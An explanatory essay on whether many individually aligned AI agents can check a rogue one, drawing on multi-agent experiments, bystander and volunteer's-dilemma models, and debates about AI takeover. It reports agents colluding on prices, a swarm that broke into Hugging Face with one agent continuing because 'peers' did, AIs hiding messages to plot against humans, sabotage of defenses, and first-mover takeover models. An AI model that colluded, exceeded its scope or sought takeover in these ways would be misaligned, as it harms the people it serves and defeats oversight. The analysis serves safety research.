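# Does a crowd of individually aligned AI agents check a single rogue one?

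## What does it mean for aligned agents to check a rogue one?

An AI agent is a model, now usually a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings. Companies run many agents side by side, and agents with different owners increasingly interact in shared code and in markets. Some agents go wrong. Many people expect that the others, if they are aligned (roughly, if they do what people want), will together stop a rogue one.

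A company might use twelve agents to review its security alerts. An alert comes in because a service account copied several gigabytes to an outside server shortly after its permissions changed. The agent on duty either passes the alert to a human or closes it as harmless. Eleven of the agents judge alerts well, but the twelfth closes every alert it gets. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, built a team much like this one out of language models, with several bad reviewers instead of one.

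The other eleven reviewers don't stop the bad one just by doing their own work well. If the company divides the alerts evenly, one in twelve goes to the bad reviewer, so about 8% of real break-ins get through however good the rest are. An attacker who can steer alerts to that reviewer gets everything through. To stop the bad reviewer, one of the eleven has to look at its alerts and notice that it closed one it should have passed on. That agent then has to convince the others that this was more than an honest mistake. Some of them need permission to reopen the alerts or report the matter, and have to do so before the files are gone. The company could instead send every alert to all twelve and go with the majority. The bad reviewer would then lose each vote eleven to one without anyone having to notice it, as long as the eleven don't start copying it.

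### Agent, rogue, check

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agency by autonomy, efficacy (power to affect the surroundings), goal complexity and generality. The most useful notion here is the action space, which *How are AI agents used?* (2026) defines as the set of actions an agent can take in the world. An agent's tools determine that set. ChatGPT can read a user's Google Drive only if the user has enabled a tool that reaches it. Similarly, an agent that reviews alerts with only the tools "pass on" and "close" cannot suspend a colleague's account, even when the case for doing so is clear.

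A rogue agent is one that pursues a goal its developer and users did not want. The goal may come from the agent's training, from an injected instruction (text that an attacker plants in a file or web page the agent reads) or from a compromise of the system it runs on. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), from a software-security project, lists rogue agents among the ten main risks and describes them by their misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

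An agent's goals are hard to see from outside, so *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) counts an agent as being in a "rogue state" once it proposes or carries out a prohibited action. Other agents can observe this, but the definition misses a rogue that does damage within the rules, such as the twelfth reviewer, whose job is to close alerts. Judging agents by results is no safer, because, as Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none.

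To check a rogue agent is to prevent, stop or reverse the harm it does. Aligned agents don't check it just by disagreeing with it, or by refusing to take part if it can carry on alone. To prevent harm, someone has to review an action before it takes effect. A later review can still reverse some harms, since anyone with the right permissions can reopen a closed alert, but it can't undo the theft of a customer database.

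### Aligned to what?

"Individually aligned" runs together three crowds that have quite different reasons to stop a rogue.

Agents are aligned to a shared goal when they all value the same outcome, such as everyone's safety. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets a strict test for this, requiring the agents to have identical preferences over outcomes. Two agents that each want the same prize for themselves fail the test. So do most human teams, because their members want to win but also care who scores. AI agents can pass it more easily, because designers can give many of them the same objective. Every agent in such a crowd has a reason to stop a rogue whenever the harm it would do outweighs the downsides of stopping it.

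Aligned agents may still get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now an old model, to let emergency vehicles through by pulling over to the right, as in America, and another to pull over to the left, the rule they used for India. Together the two copies failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers expect such failures to become less common as models get better at communicating.

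Training each agent to behave well does not by itself produce a crowd with a shared goal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents did but behaved less ethically. According to Anthropic's alignment blog, the teams in the software tasks split up the work, and no agent kept track of the overall ethical goal.

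An agent is aligned to a principal when it faithfully serves its own user or owner, whose interests may differ from those of others. This is the usual case for commercial agents. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) argues that if one agent is perfectly aligned to organisation A and another to organisation B, we should expect B's agent not to be aligned with A.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this mathematically. In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 and a seaside road worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces its value to each of them by 3 on the motorway or 2 by the sea. Suppose each car pursues exactly what its passenger wants. If the other car takes the seaside road, the motorway yields 6 and the seaside road 0; if the other takes the motorway, they yield 3 and 2. Both cars therefore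 take the motorway and each passenger gets 3, although the average would have been 4 if one car had taken the seaside road. The paper proves that such a loss can be arbitrarily large in a game with a single equilibrium (an outcome from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice), even when every agent serves its principal perfectly and plays without error.

The same problem arises with a rogue agent as with congestion. An agent that works for a bank has no instruction to spend the bank's money on stopping a rogue from robbing a hospital, and the bank might well object if it did.

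Self-interested agents have reason to stop a rogue only if it threatens them. Their owners may have told them to make money and nothing else, or they may have picked up goals that nobody intended, in which case calling them "aligned" is a stretch. Their motive can be strong, since an agent that loses its computers or funds can do little to pursue its goals. But they have little reason to stop a rogue that leaves them alone or pays them. In one of the experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight profit-maximising agents set prices in a simulated market. Given a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicit price floors. Colluding with rivals paid better than competing with them, and a deal with a rogue might also pay better than fighting it.

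### Five conditions

Whichever crowd it is, a check that depends on the agents' own initiative needs five things:

1. Someone notices what the rogue is doing.
2. The others believe it.
3. Enough of them act.
4. Together they are strong enough.
5. They act in time.

"Notice" and "believe" describe conduct here: an agent believes a report if it acts as though the report were true.

Bibb Latané and John Darley's bystander model, which *Empowering bystanders* applies to bullying at universities, is a similar list for people. A person must notice an event, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility, decide how to help and then do it. Failure at an early step prevents the later ones. Groups are notorious for failing at the third step, because each person thinks that someone else will take charge. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examines the same diffusion of responsibility among AI agents and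 favours giving one agent authority over the outcome. The human model ends with one person acting, which is often enough when that person can ring the police. Agents that can't call for outside help need enough strength to stop the rogue themselves, which is why the fourth condition is necessary.

Anthropic has tested something close to the first two. To see whether models notice a liar, it had an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world the agent could not observe. The agent relied on four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but the agent was not warned that any source might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, the routing accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while the stronger Mythos 5 stayed at about 0.85.

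The other test measured whether groups could correct a mistaken belief. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for instance in a hiring decision. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and facts known to only one agent each favoured the right one, so an agent had to speak up against the apparent consensus and the others had to listen. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

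An agent may also notice misbehavior without acting on it. When a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, one agent noted in its recorded reasoning that the exploit was outside the intended scope, then added, "peers doing it. We should continue". Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation that August, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others.

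When an outcome depends on several uncertain steps all succeeding, it is less likely than any one of them. If five independent steps each succeed 80% of the time, all five succeed with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each, the probability is 59%, and for all five to succeed 90% of the time, each must succeed about 98% of the time. Making one step certain while the others stay at 80% raises the total only from 33% to 41%.

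Real steps are not independent, so the 33% is an illustration and no estimate. Multiplying is still correct if each figure is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did:

P(check) = P(noticed) × P(believed, given noticed) × P(enough act, given both) × …

and so on through strength and time. Someone who knows only that each step works 80% of the time overall can conclude very little, because the answer may lie anywhere between 0 and 80%. Perhaps the same fifth of cases defeats every step, say because in those cases the rogue hides unusually well. Then the check works in all the others. Or each step fails in a different fifth of cases, and the check never works at all.

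The links probably interfere with each other, because suspicion helps an agent catch a liar but also makes it less likely to heed a lone dissenter with a true warning. Anthropic says of its two tests that increasing general scepticism to fix one failure worsens the other.

Having more agents should help most with noticing a problem, since only one has to spot it. If each of the eleven honest reviewers has a 20% chance of spotting the problem, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one will is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91%. If the eleven are copies of one model that all see or all miss the same things, the probability is still only 20%. In these correlated failures, many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, a prompt or an environment. They are common in Anthropic's swarms. In one run, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same moment created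 a code branch with the same name. Worse, Anderson adds, whatever turned one agent rogue may be a feature of the shared environment and turn the others too, leaving no aligned agents to do the checking. Anderson therefore wants monitors to be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different model families.

### Three scales

When a team of agents works inside one system, an operator writes their instructions, can keep logs, decides which tools each agent gets and can switch any of them off. The aligned agents rarely need to be strong enough to stop a rogue agent themselves, because if one reviewer alerts a human in time, the human can stop it.

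On the open internet and in markets, nobody holds that position. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) tested a small case in which AI agents representing a professor and several teaching assistants had to arrange a meeting. One faulty agent answered promptly but always had an excuse. With one underlying model, the professor's agent often booked the meeting with everyone else, then cancelled it when the faulty agent raised a conflict. With another, it often left the meeting unbooked and waited for the professor to decide. Other agents can't easily refute an excuse that an agent makes on behalf of its own principal. Complaining to that principal may not help much either, since *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent can behave harmfully without its principal having specified the behavior or even knowing about it.

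The largest scale is a contest for control of the world, in which a rogue agent, or many copies of it, tries to gain power that people and other agents cannot take back. Nobody can run that contest as an experiment, so researchers have to rely on theory, history and analogy with smaller cases. In their survey of multi-agent risks, Hammond and colleagues chose to stay with "more concrete examples at a more modest scale".

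The analogies need care because, as Großmann argues more generally, success at one level of organisation does not guarantee success at the next. The five conditions suggest why. A team may reliably contain its rogues because an operator has an off switch, and without that operator it is again uncertain whether the fourth condition holds. A company whose reviewers miss a break-in can investigate, rearrange the team and do better next month, but a world that has lost control to a rogue may get no second attempt.

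Negative results generalize no better than positive ones. Magistrali and Shani's reviewers had no tools and made no plans, and their instructions rewarded them for matching their partner's choice. If such a team gives way to a few stubborn members, that is weak evidence about defenders who can investigate, have weapons of their own and stand to lose everything. Anthropic expects agents outside its tests to behave less alike than its test swarms did, since they will have different histories and will not all be copies of Claude. Agents in a market may be more independent of one another than the eleven reviewers are, but a market lacks the off switch.

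## Why do people expect many AIs to contain a bad one?

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its co-founder Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy why it wanted to spread powerful AI widely. In remarks that Elektor Magazine quotes, Altman said humanity copes with a Dr. Evil because most humans are good and together they can contain the bad ones. He thought it likely that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way.

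Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said much the same on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024. If an AI goes rogue, he expects "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He thinks AI will improve gradually while many groups add guardrails, and that some of them will build systems that are both smart and controllable, so any rogue would face existing defenses. He also expects few rogues, because he thinks an AI won't have a drive to dominate unless someone builds it in.

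Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued on Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2025 that powerful AIs would check one another, much as cybersecurity teams track attacks and share fixes before a threat spreads. He reasoned that the big developers would advance at roughly the same pace, with progress moving "a click ahead, not a galaxy ahead", as eWeek reported in *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan*. SecurityInfoWatch's *Editor's Note* quotes him on "thousands of millions of AI agents" protecting a person from an intruder.

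Beren Millidge (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that other AIs can contain a single rogue and shut it down if enough of them are aligned and defense is at least about as easy as offense. He compares rogue AIs to criminals and sociopaths, who make up a noticeable share of the population but don't take over a society that keeps them under control.

### From human society to a society of AIs

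Human society contains most of its villains partly for reasons that don't apply to AI. Someone who wants to rule a country needs soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, any of whom may refuse or expose the plan. Constitutions split power among offices. Rulers also die, and Alexander's empire broke up soon after his death. An AI could staff its conspiracy with copies of itself, would not have to die, and might be able to make itself smarter.

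Some people who want to keep power dispersed propose a "society of AIs" that shares the work of policing. A single dominant police AI could do this too, but only if it were well aligned and whoever built the first powerful system chose to use it that way. It would also concentrate power, which these people want to avoid. In a society of AIs, many AIs would do ordinary work, such as planning holidays or running a warehouse, and step in when one AI or a group of them gathered too much power. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, the book *Gaming the Future* expresses a similar hope that a variety of AIs would reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution.

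Designers could give AIs some human frailties, such as a limited lifespan or imperfect copying, and train them to dislike using power heavy-handedly. But the frailties only help if every AI runs on hardware or software that enforces them, and anyone who wants a more capable AI has a reason to run it on a system that doesn't.

### Defenders get stronger too

The most detailed case is *My response to AI 2027* (2025) by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. It replies to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of the scenario's two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 wins the trust of governments, fills the world with factories and, in mid-2030, kills almost everyone with a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone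 else's defenses stay roughly where they are. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and even aging by 2029. Buterin asks what happens if the defenders get superpowers too.

He starts with the plague, and estimates that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, instant testing and quarantine by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks is enough to stop even measles. Sensors that recognise unfamiliar viruses would make it hard to release one unnoticed. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

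He is just as hopeful about software. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find plenty of bugs, but if everyone has one, developers will find the bugs before they release the code. He concedes that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among experts. To protect people from a manipulative AI, he wants everyone to have a slightly weaker AI that is loyal to them and analyses what they see online. These defenses needn't be perfect, because an AI that already holds a strong position has good reason not to attack if the attack would probably fail at least in part.

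Buterin lists three preconditions for all this. Consensus-1 must not control the local authorities that run physical security, it must not be able to hack everybody's defenses at once, and it must not dominate the media so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

Buterin would rather protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") than hunt down attackers, and this changes which of the five conditions matter. An air filter installed beforehand works even if nobody notices an attack, believes a warning or decides to fight. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that armour is better where it is feasible, but doubts that it always is. People deal with murder by hunting murderers, since they can't give everyone armour that would make murder impossible. He would accept some misaligned AIs as long as the most powerful ones are aligned.

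### Rivals in each other's way

Altman, LeCun and Buterin all count on some AIs being good. Another argument assumes only that the bad ones have different goals. An AI that wants to turn the world into paperclips and one that wants to turn it into pencils can't both succeed, so each threatens the other as well as people. When one of them comes close to taking over, the rest have reason to stop it, even if that means helping humans.

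Millidge uses multiplayer strategy games to explain why the leader may not win. Against the computer, a leading player keeps pulling further ahead, because more land brings more science and soldiers, which bring more land. Human opponents see this coming and gang up on the leader, who can beat any one of them but not all at once. After enough diplomacy, the players usually settle into two evenly matched blocs. Millidge expects something similar of AIs that emerge at about the same time. He grants that the effect was weaker in history, when states communicated slowly and cared about more than relative power.

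Rivalry might also push a rogue AI into attacking too early. Suppose it has a 10% chance of defeating humanity today or a 20% chance next year, and would then have to win a fair fight against every other AI. If there are five AIs today and twenty next year, its overall chance of winning is 10% × 1/5 = 2% if it attacks now and 20% × 1/20 = 1% if it waits. It therefore does better to attack now, even though it has a 90% chance of failing against humanity and giving people a warning. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever the number of AIs grows proportionally faster than the rogue's chance of defeating humanity and the rogue can't ally with the others.

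The blogger xuenay (2016) thought it far from obvious that humanity could play AIs off against each other, since people might be harmed in a conflict between them. To xuenay, it seemed more likely that superintelligent agents would manipulate humans. Having more AI projects also makes it more likely that at least one will lose control of its AI.

### The argument, premise by premise

Without the analogies, the case for a crowd containing one rogue comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

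| Step | Condition it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Most agents are aligned. | Enough of them act, since many might be willing. | Whether they share a goal or each serve a different owner; whether they stay aligned |
| 2. The rogue has a small share of the resources. | They are strong enough, if they pool theirs and defense isn't much dearer than offense. | Whether the share stays small for long enough |
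| 3. The others lose if the rogue wins. | Enough of them act, since they have a motive. | Whether each leaves the cost to the rest, or does better by dealing with the rogue |
| 4. So they will stop it. | None of its own | Whether anyone notices, whether the others believe it, and whether they act in time |

No premise supports three of the five conditions. The Dr. Evil comparison makes this easy to miss because everyone already knows who Dr. Evil is. Huang's comparison better supports the assumption that someone will notice an attack, since security teams constantly watch for them. But a fix shared after the first attack only protects later victims, and in a contest for control of the world, the first attack may hit everyone. Buterin proposes sensors to detect some kinds of attack and passive defenses that make it less necessary for anyone to notice the others.

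The claim that most agents are aligned is also less certain than it seems. Most people turn out decent despite their differences and very different upbringings, but AIs may succeed or fail together. In a 2023 draft called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each powerful AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a single AI takes sole control, humanity has a 10% chance that it is aligned. In a large population, about a tenth would be aligned, and these could speak up for humanity or form coalitions with it. The philosophers therefore tentatively prefer many AIs, even when most are bad. Their main worry is that humans might become civilian casualties in long wars between AIs.

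If each of twenty AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But if any flaw in one is shared by all, either all twenty are aligned (10%) or none is (90%), and the crowd is no safer than a single AI. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski leans towards the second case, arguing that even hundreds of top AI companies would all train their models with similar methods on similar data.

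A majority of aligned AIs may also not last. Millidge is sympathetic to a world of many AIs, but he worries that competition erodes alignment. An AI that spends part of its effort on helping humans may lose out to one that spends all of it on growth.

### The AIs might make a deal

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, challenged the balance-of-power argument on his blog Cold Takes in 2022. He claimed that AIs could defeat all of humanity combined without being any smarter than people. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. So whoever trains the first AI that can do what a human does remotely from a computer could use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That number equals roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more machines and research how to run themselves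 more cheaply.

Karnofsky argues that people should take no comfort in many companies and governments having their own AIs. If the AIs side with each other, the outcome depends on the combined strength of all the AIs relative to that of all the humans. The AIs that people turn to for help might be part of the plot.

But Karnofsky assumes that "for some weird reason" people consistently design AIs that coordinate against them, and then works out what would follow. This shows that nobody can take help from other AIs for granted, but it gives little evidence about how likely they are to refuse it.

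Ruthenis (2023), in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, tries to explain why AIs that distrust each other would plot together. Ruthenis imagines two colonial powers that hate each other arriving in a tribe's territory, where a clever member of the tribe offers each of them help against the other. The powers deal with each other far more often than with the tribe, and they understand each other's hints. They soon discover the scheme, use it as leverage in their own talks and agree on a division that leaves the tribe out. AIs could likewise negotiate faster and more precisely with each other than with people. They might hide messages in ordinary text, or predict each other's choices without communicating because good reasoners reason alike. To enforce the bargain, they could jointly build a successor whose goals are a weighted mix of theirs and give it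 their resources. People couldn't join such a deal because they couldn't tell whether the successor shared their values.

Commenters on that post challenged its account of colonial history. One replied that colonial powers mostly fought each other and that tribes took different sides, sometimes to their advantage. The same commenter expects some AIs to be partly aligned. These could naturally rally around humanity's interests, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War, while selfish AIs would band together only out of necessity. Another commenter argued that the way companies run software gives an AI little opportunity to plot, because the system handles one request, keeps no record of it and isn't told who sent it. This makes plotting hard for a chatbot that answers isolated questions, but less so for agents that work on a task for days and leave notes for each other.

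In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, one commenter imagined humanity offering a misaligned AI 80% of all future resources to defeat two others, when it would get only a third by splitting them equally with those AIs. Ruthenis answered that people couldn't enforce the bargain, so the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. Lukas Finnveden doubted that humanity would credibly offer so much. He expects several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

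Demski points out that in *AI 2027* all the best AIs belong to one coalition, which would have to build the defenses Buterin wants. The coalition wouldn't have to fight, because it could build those defenses badly. Tom Davidson, who is more hopeful about defense, suggests that a company could test its AI by asking both it and human experts to list the fifty most promising defensive projects. If the AI left out a great idea that the experts had, that would be evidence against it. Kokotajlo doubts that this evidence would persuade enough people. An AI that neglects a project may be sabotaging it or may just have different priorities, and staff who wanted to shut the AI down would have to win over colleagues who still trusted it. The dispute is about whether others would believe a warning, which no premise in the table covers.

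Karnofsky himself hopes that AIs can supervise each other. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, also from 2022, suggests training some AIs solely to find and patch security holes. An AI with broader aims might keep quiet about a hole until it could exploit it, but these would be rewarded only for reporting holes. If several competed, each would have to find holes that the others had missed. Karnofsky would also make the supervisors different from each other so that they find it harder to coordinate. But when two AIs accuse each other, people may be unable to tell who is right, like an eight-year-old listening to two adults argue. He has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

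### The first one might win

Even a crowd of aligned AIs can't check a rogue that wins before the crowd has formed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between two power-seeking AIs, one of which starts later. Each goes through a takeoff, after which it acts on its own and can plan an attack or a defense. The leader then prepares an attack that will permanently disable the other AI unless that AI finishes its defense first.

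Let T be the takeoff time, A the time to plan and carry out an attack, D the time to do the same for a defense, and L the lag between the two AIs. The attack comes at T + A and the defense is ready at L + T + D. T appears on both sides and cancels out, so the leader prevails exactly when

A < L + D

The second AI survives only if the lag plus the time it needs for its defense is no longer than the attack. If the attack takes 30 units of time, the defense 3 and the lag is 15, the defense is ready at 18 and both AIs survive. If the attack takes 6 and the lag is 60, the attack is over before the second AI can start its defense. When the two philosophers treat these figures as averages with a little random variation, the probability of a single winner is about 0.3% in the first case and almost 100% in the second.

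Nobody knows the real figures, but a rough idea of which is longest is often enough. Suppose someone expects lags of months, and attacks and defenses that take days. They give a 91% chance that the lag alone is longer than the attack time, and a further 1% chance that only the defense time is. So the probability that one AI prevails is at least 92%. In the remaining 8%, the outcome depends on whether lag and defense together take longer than the attack.

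More AIs make a single winner less likely. The leader has to satisfy the inequality against every rival and divide its resources among more attacks. An AI that doesn't know whether it is the leader also has more potential attackers to fear, which favours defending over attacking. But extra rivals help only if they are close behind. If the leader needs 30 units of time for an attack, it will succeed against a hundred rivals that lag by 60, unless having so many targets slows it down a great deal. It will fail against a single rival that lags by 15.

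In the model, the AIs also weigh costs and benefits, and the leader almost always attacks unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or a refusal to trade. A crowd might therefore deter an attacker even if it couldn't destroy one.

Some of the assumptions are very restrictive. Attacks succeed completely or not at all, a finished defense works against every attacker, and the AIs meet only once. They also don't bargain, which rules out a peaceful settlement and the plots that worry Ruthenis. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the no-bargaining assumption by arguing that the leader can't credibly promise to hold back, since it would still gain from attacking after the other AI had made concessions.

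The model's biggest limitation for the question of a rogue is that each AI defends only itself. None of them helps another or shares a finished defense, so the model may underestimate a crowd that cooperates. On the other hand, the inequality only gives the condition for several AIs to survive, which doesn't mean that the others stop the rogue. The rogue survives too, and may go on harming people or weaker agents.

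Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lead is already too long. He would feel better if several American companies were within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to take more than three months. Davidson replies that a six-month delay seems fine because physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. Defenders who lag by six months would have 18 months to prepare if a takeover takes 24 months, but a takeover that takes three months would be over before they caught up.

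Millidge leans toward expecting many AIs rather than one dominant one, partly because of timing. A leader pulls away only if it can double its abilities in much less time than its lead over the next competitor. Training a successor now takes three to six months, which leaves time for few rounds of self-improvement in a close race, and adding chips and power plants takes even longer. The quickest way to stop the competition would be a cyberattack on rival labs, so much depends on those labs' security. Millidge points out that the same security that keeps a misaligned AI from crippling its rivals would also keep an aligned AI from disabling a misaligned one.

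## Will each agent act, or leave it to the others?

Suppose a hundred companies each own an AI agent, and all of them would lose money if a rogue agent succeeded. Together they could stop it for much less than they would lose. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group like this may still fail to act, even when every member is rational and they all agree on what they want and how to get it.

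Olson, an economist, wrote about trade unions, farm lobbies and cartels. Such groups seek collective goods, meaning that once one member provides the good, nobody can keep the other members from benefiting. When a strike raises wages at a factory, the workers who refused to strike get the rise too. Stopping a rogue is usually a collective good, because it makes the companies that did nothing as safe as those that helped stop it.

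A self-interested member will provide such a good alone only if its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost. If V is the benefit to the group, F the fraction that goes to one member and C the cost, the condition is

F × V > C

Suppose stopping the rogue costs $200,000 and saves the hundred companies $10 million, divided equally. Any company that did it alone would pay $200,000 to save $100,000, so none does, although the group would save fifty times the cost. Each member's share of the benefit shrinks as a group grows, which is why Olson expected larger groups to fall further short of what would be best for them.

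Someone is more likely to act when one member of the group has much more to lose than the others. If one company stood to lose $500,000 of the $10 million, it would pay, and the other 99 would be protected for free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might help explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of NATO's costs. Similarly, a big cloud provider might fight a rogue that a thousand small firms would leave alone, but it would stop once doing more no longer benefited it.

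### One volunteer is enough

Some checks need only one agent to act. If one of the eleven honest reviewers reports the twelfth, the other ten don't have to. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), and *Let George Do It* presents the game as a simple version of Olson's problem.

N agents decide at the same moment whether to act. Every agent gains b if at least one acts, and nothing if none does. Each agent that acts loses c, which is smaller than b. So each agent would prefer that another act, but would rather act itself than have nobody act.

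The game has N tidy solutions, in each of which one particular agent acts and the rest stay out. Agents that can't communicate have no way to settle on one of them. If they are all alike, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is one in which each acts with the same probability. Let q be the probability that an agent stays out. An agent that acts gets b − c for certain. An agent that stays out gets b unless the other N − 1 all stay out too, so it can expect b × (1 − q^(N−1)). It will leave the choice to chance only if both options are equally good, which means that

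q^(N−1) = c/b

Nobody acts with probability q^N. Raising both sides to the power N/(N−1) gives

P(nobody acts) = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If the burden of acting is a fifth of the benefit it brings each agent, the chance that no one acts is 4% with two agents, 17% with ten, and nearly 20% with a hundred. Each agent's chance of acting falls from 80% in a group of two to 1.6% in a group of a hundred, so having more agents doesn't make up for each one being less likely to act.

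The harm from adding agents is limited, though. The exponent falls toward 1 as N grows, so the probability that nobody acts never exceeds c/b. If the burden of raising the alarm is a hundredth of the benefit to each agent, that probability is at most 1%, however large the crowd. The model therefore supports reducing the burden of reporting more than it supports keeping crowds small.

People free-ride less than the formula predicts. In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993), students in Mannheim chose whether to act, for real money and at a cost of half the benefit. The formula predicts that 50% will stay out in pairs and 84% in groups of five, but 39% and 72% did. The students weren't actually matched with each other, but at those rates nobody would have acted in 15% of pairs and 19% of groups of five, compared with predictions of 25% and 42%.

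The experiment also tested groups in which one player had a lower cost of acting than the rest. The mixed equilibrium has the absurd implication that if three people see someone drowning and only one can swim, the swimmer is the least likely to jump in. Real pairs did the opposite. When the benefit was 100 and acting cost one player 10 and the other 50, only 5% of the low-cost players stayed out, compared with 81% of the high-cost players. This large difference in cost made it obvious who should act, but a small difference didn't in groups of five. When acting cost one player 40 and the rest 50, 70% of the low-cost players stayed out, compared with 44% of the others. An agent that alone has permission to suspend accounts is an obvious volunteer, but one that is only slightly quicker than the others may not be.

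The effect of group size depends on the details. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom 2012) shows that the chance of getting no offers of help rises with the number of players, even when only one of those who offer has to do the work. If the agents can watch each other, they also have to decide how long to wait for someone else to go first, as *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie 1994) points out. They might then all agree that someone should act and still act too late. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha 2020) finds that larger groups can be reliable when some players dislike unknown odds. The chance that someone acts may fall as players join a small group, but it reaches 100% in larger ones because some individuals always volunteer while others never do.

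### When every agent counts everyone's benefit

Agents that are aligned to a shared goal make a different calculation. Each of them counts the benefit to all N, so a successful intervention is worth Nb to every agent instead of b. The cost is still c. An agent is now indifferent between acting and staying out when q^(N−1) = c/(Nb), and

P(nobody acts) = (c/(Nb))^(N/(N−1))

With c still a fifth of b, the two crowds compare as follows.

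| Agents | Own benefit: each acts | Own benefit: nobody acts | Shared goal: each acts | Shared goal: nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 35% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% | 6% | 0.2% |

None of the agents with a shared goal has a reason to free-ride, because the burden of acting matters equally to them whoever bears it. They fail only because they don't know what the others are doing. In the crowd of a hundred, about six agents act on average when one would be enough, and about once in 500 cases nobody does. Better values can't fix this, because the probability in the table is already the best for the group if all the agents have to use the same one. They need some way to tell each other apart, such as a rota. Otherwise the duplicated effort can cause damage, for instance if six agents each restore the same database from a different backup.

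The improvement from ten agents to a hundred also assumes that every new agent brings a new beneficiary, which is often false. Eleven reviewers guarding one company's files protect the same files as two would. If the total benefit is a fixed amount B, the probability that nobody acts is (c/B)^(N/(N−1)), which rises with N. With c at 2% of B, this probability is still small, at 0.04% for two agents, 1.3% for ten and 1.9% for a hundred.

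Olson doubted that even unselfish people would act for the common good in a large group. A farmer who cared only about other farmers still wouldn't grow less to raise the price of wheat, he argued, because one farm's output makes no perceptible difference. Olson assumed that an imperceptible benefit is worthless. An agent that adds up small benefits needn't assume this, since saving a million people one cent each is worth $10,000. But real agents may not add up benefits this way.

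When each agent is aligned to a different principal, the "own benefit" columns apply, because each agent counts only its owner's gain b and cost c. The agents then free-ride just as a hundred self-interested agents would, unless their owners agree on who acts or tell them to count losses to other people.

Copies of one model might escape the dilemma without any agreement. If an agent expects its copies to choose as it does, it expects either all of them to act or none, so it should act whenever b exceeds c. But this works only if the agents reason this way, and similarity can also make agents less likely to check a rogue one. In the OpenAI swarm that broke into Hugging Face, one agent treated its peers' conduct as a reason to carry on.

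### Do language models loaf in company?

Psychologists call it "social loafing" when people make less effort as their team grows. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) looks for this in language models. The researchers passed no messages between agents, to isolate the effect of expecting to be in a group. They compared the models' reasoning with their final answers, and measured whether the models detected conflicts, weighed evidence and judged independently. They concluded that models show a measurable bystander effect.

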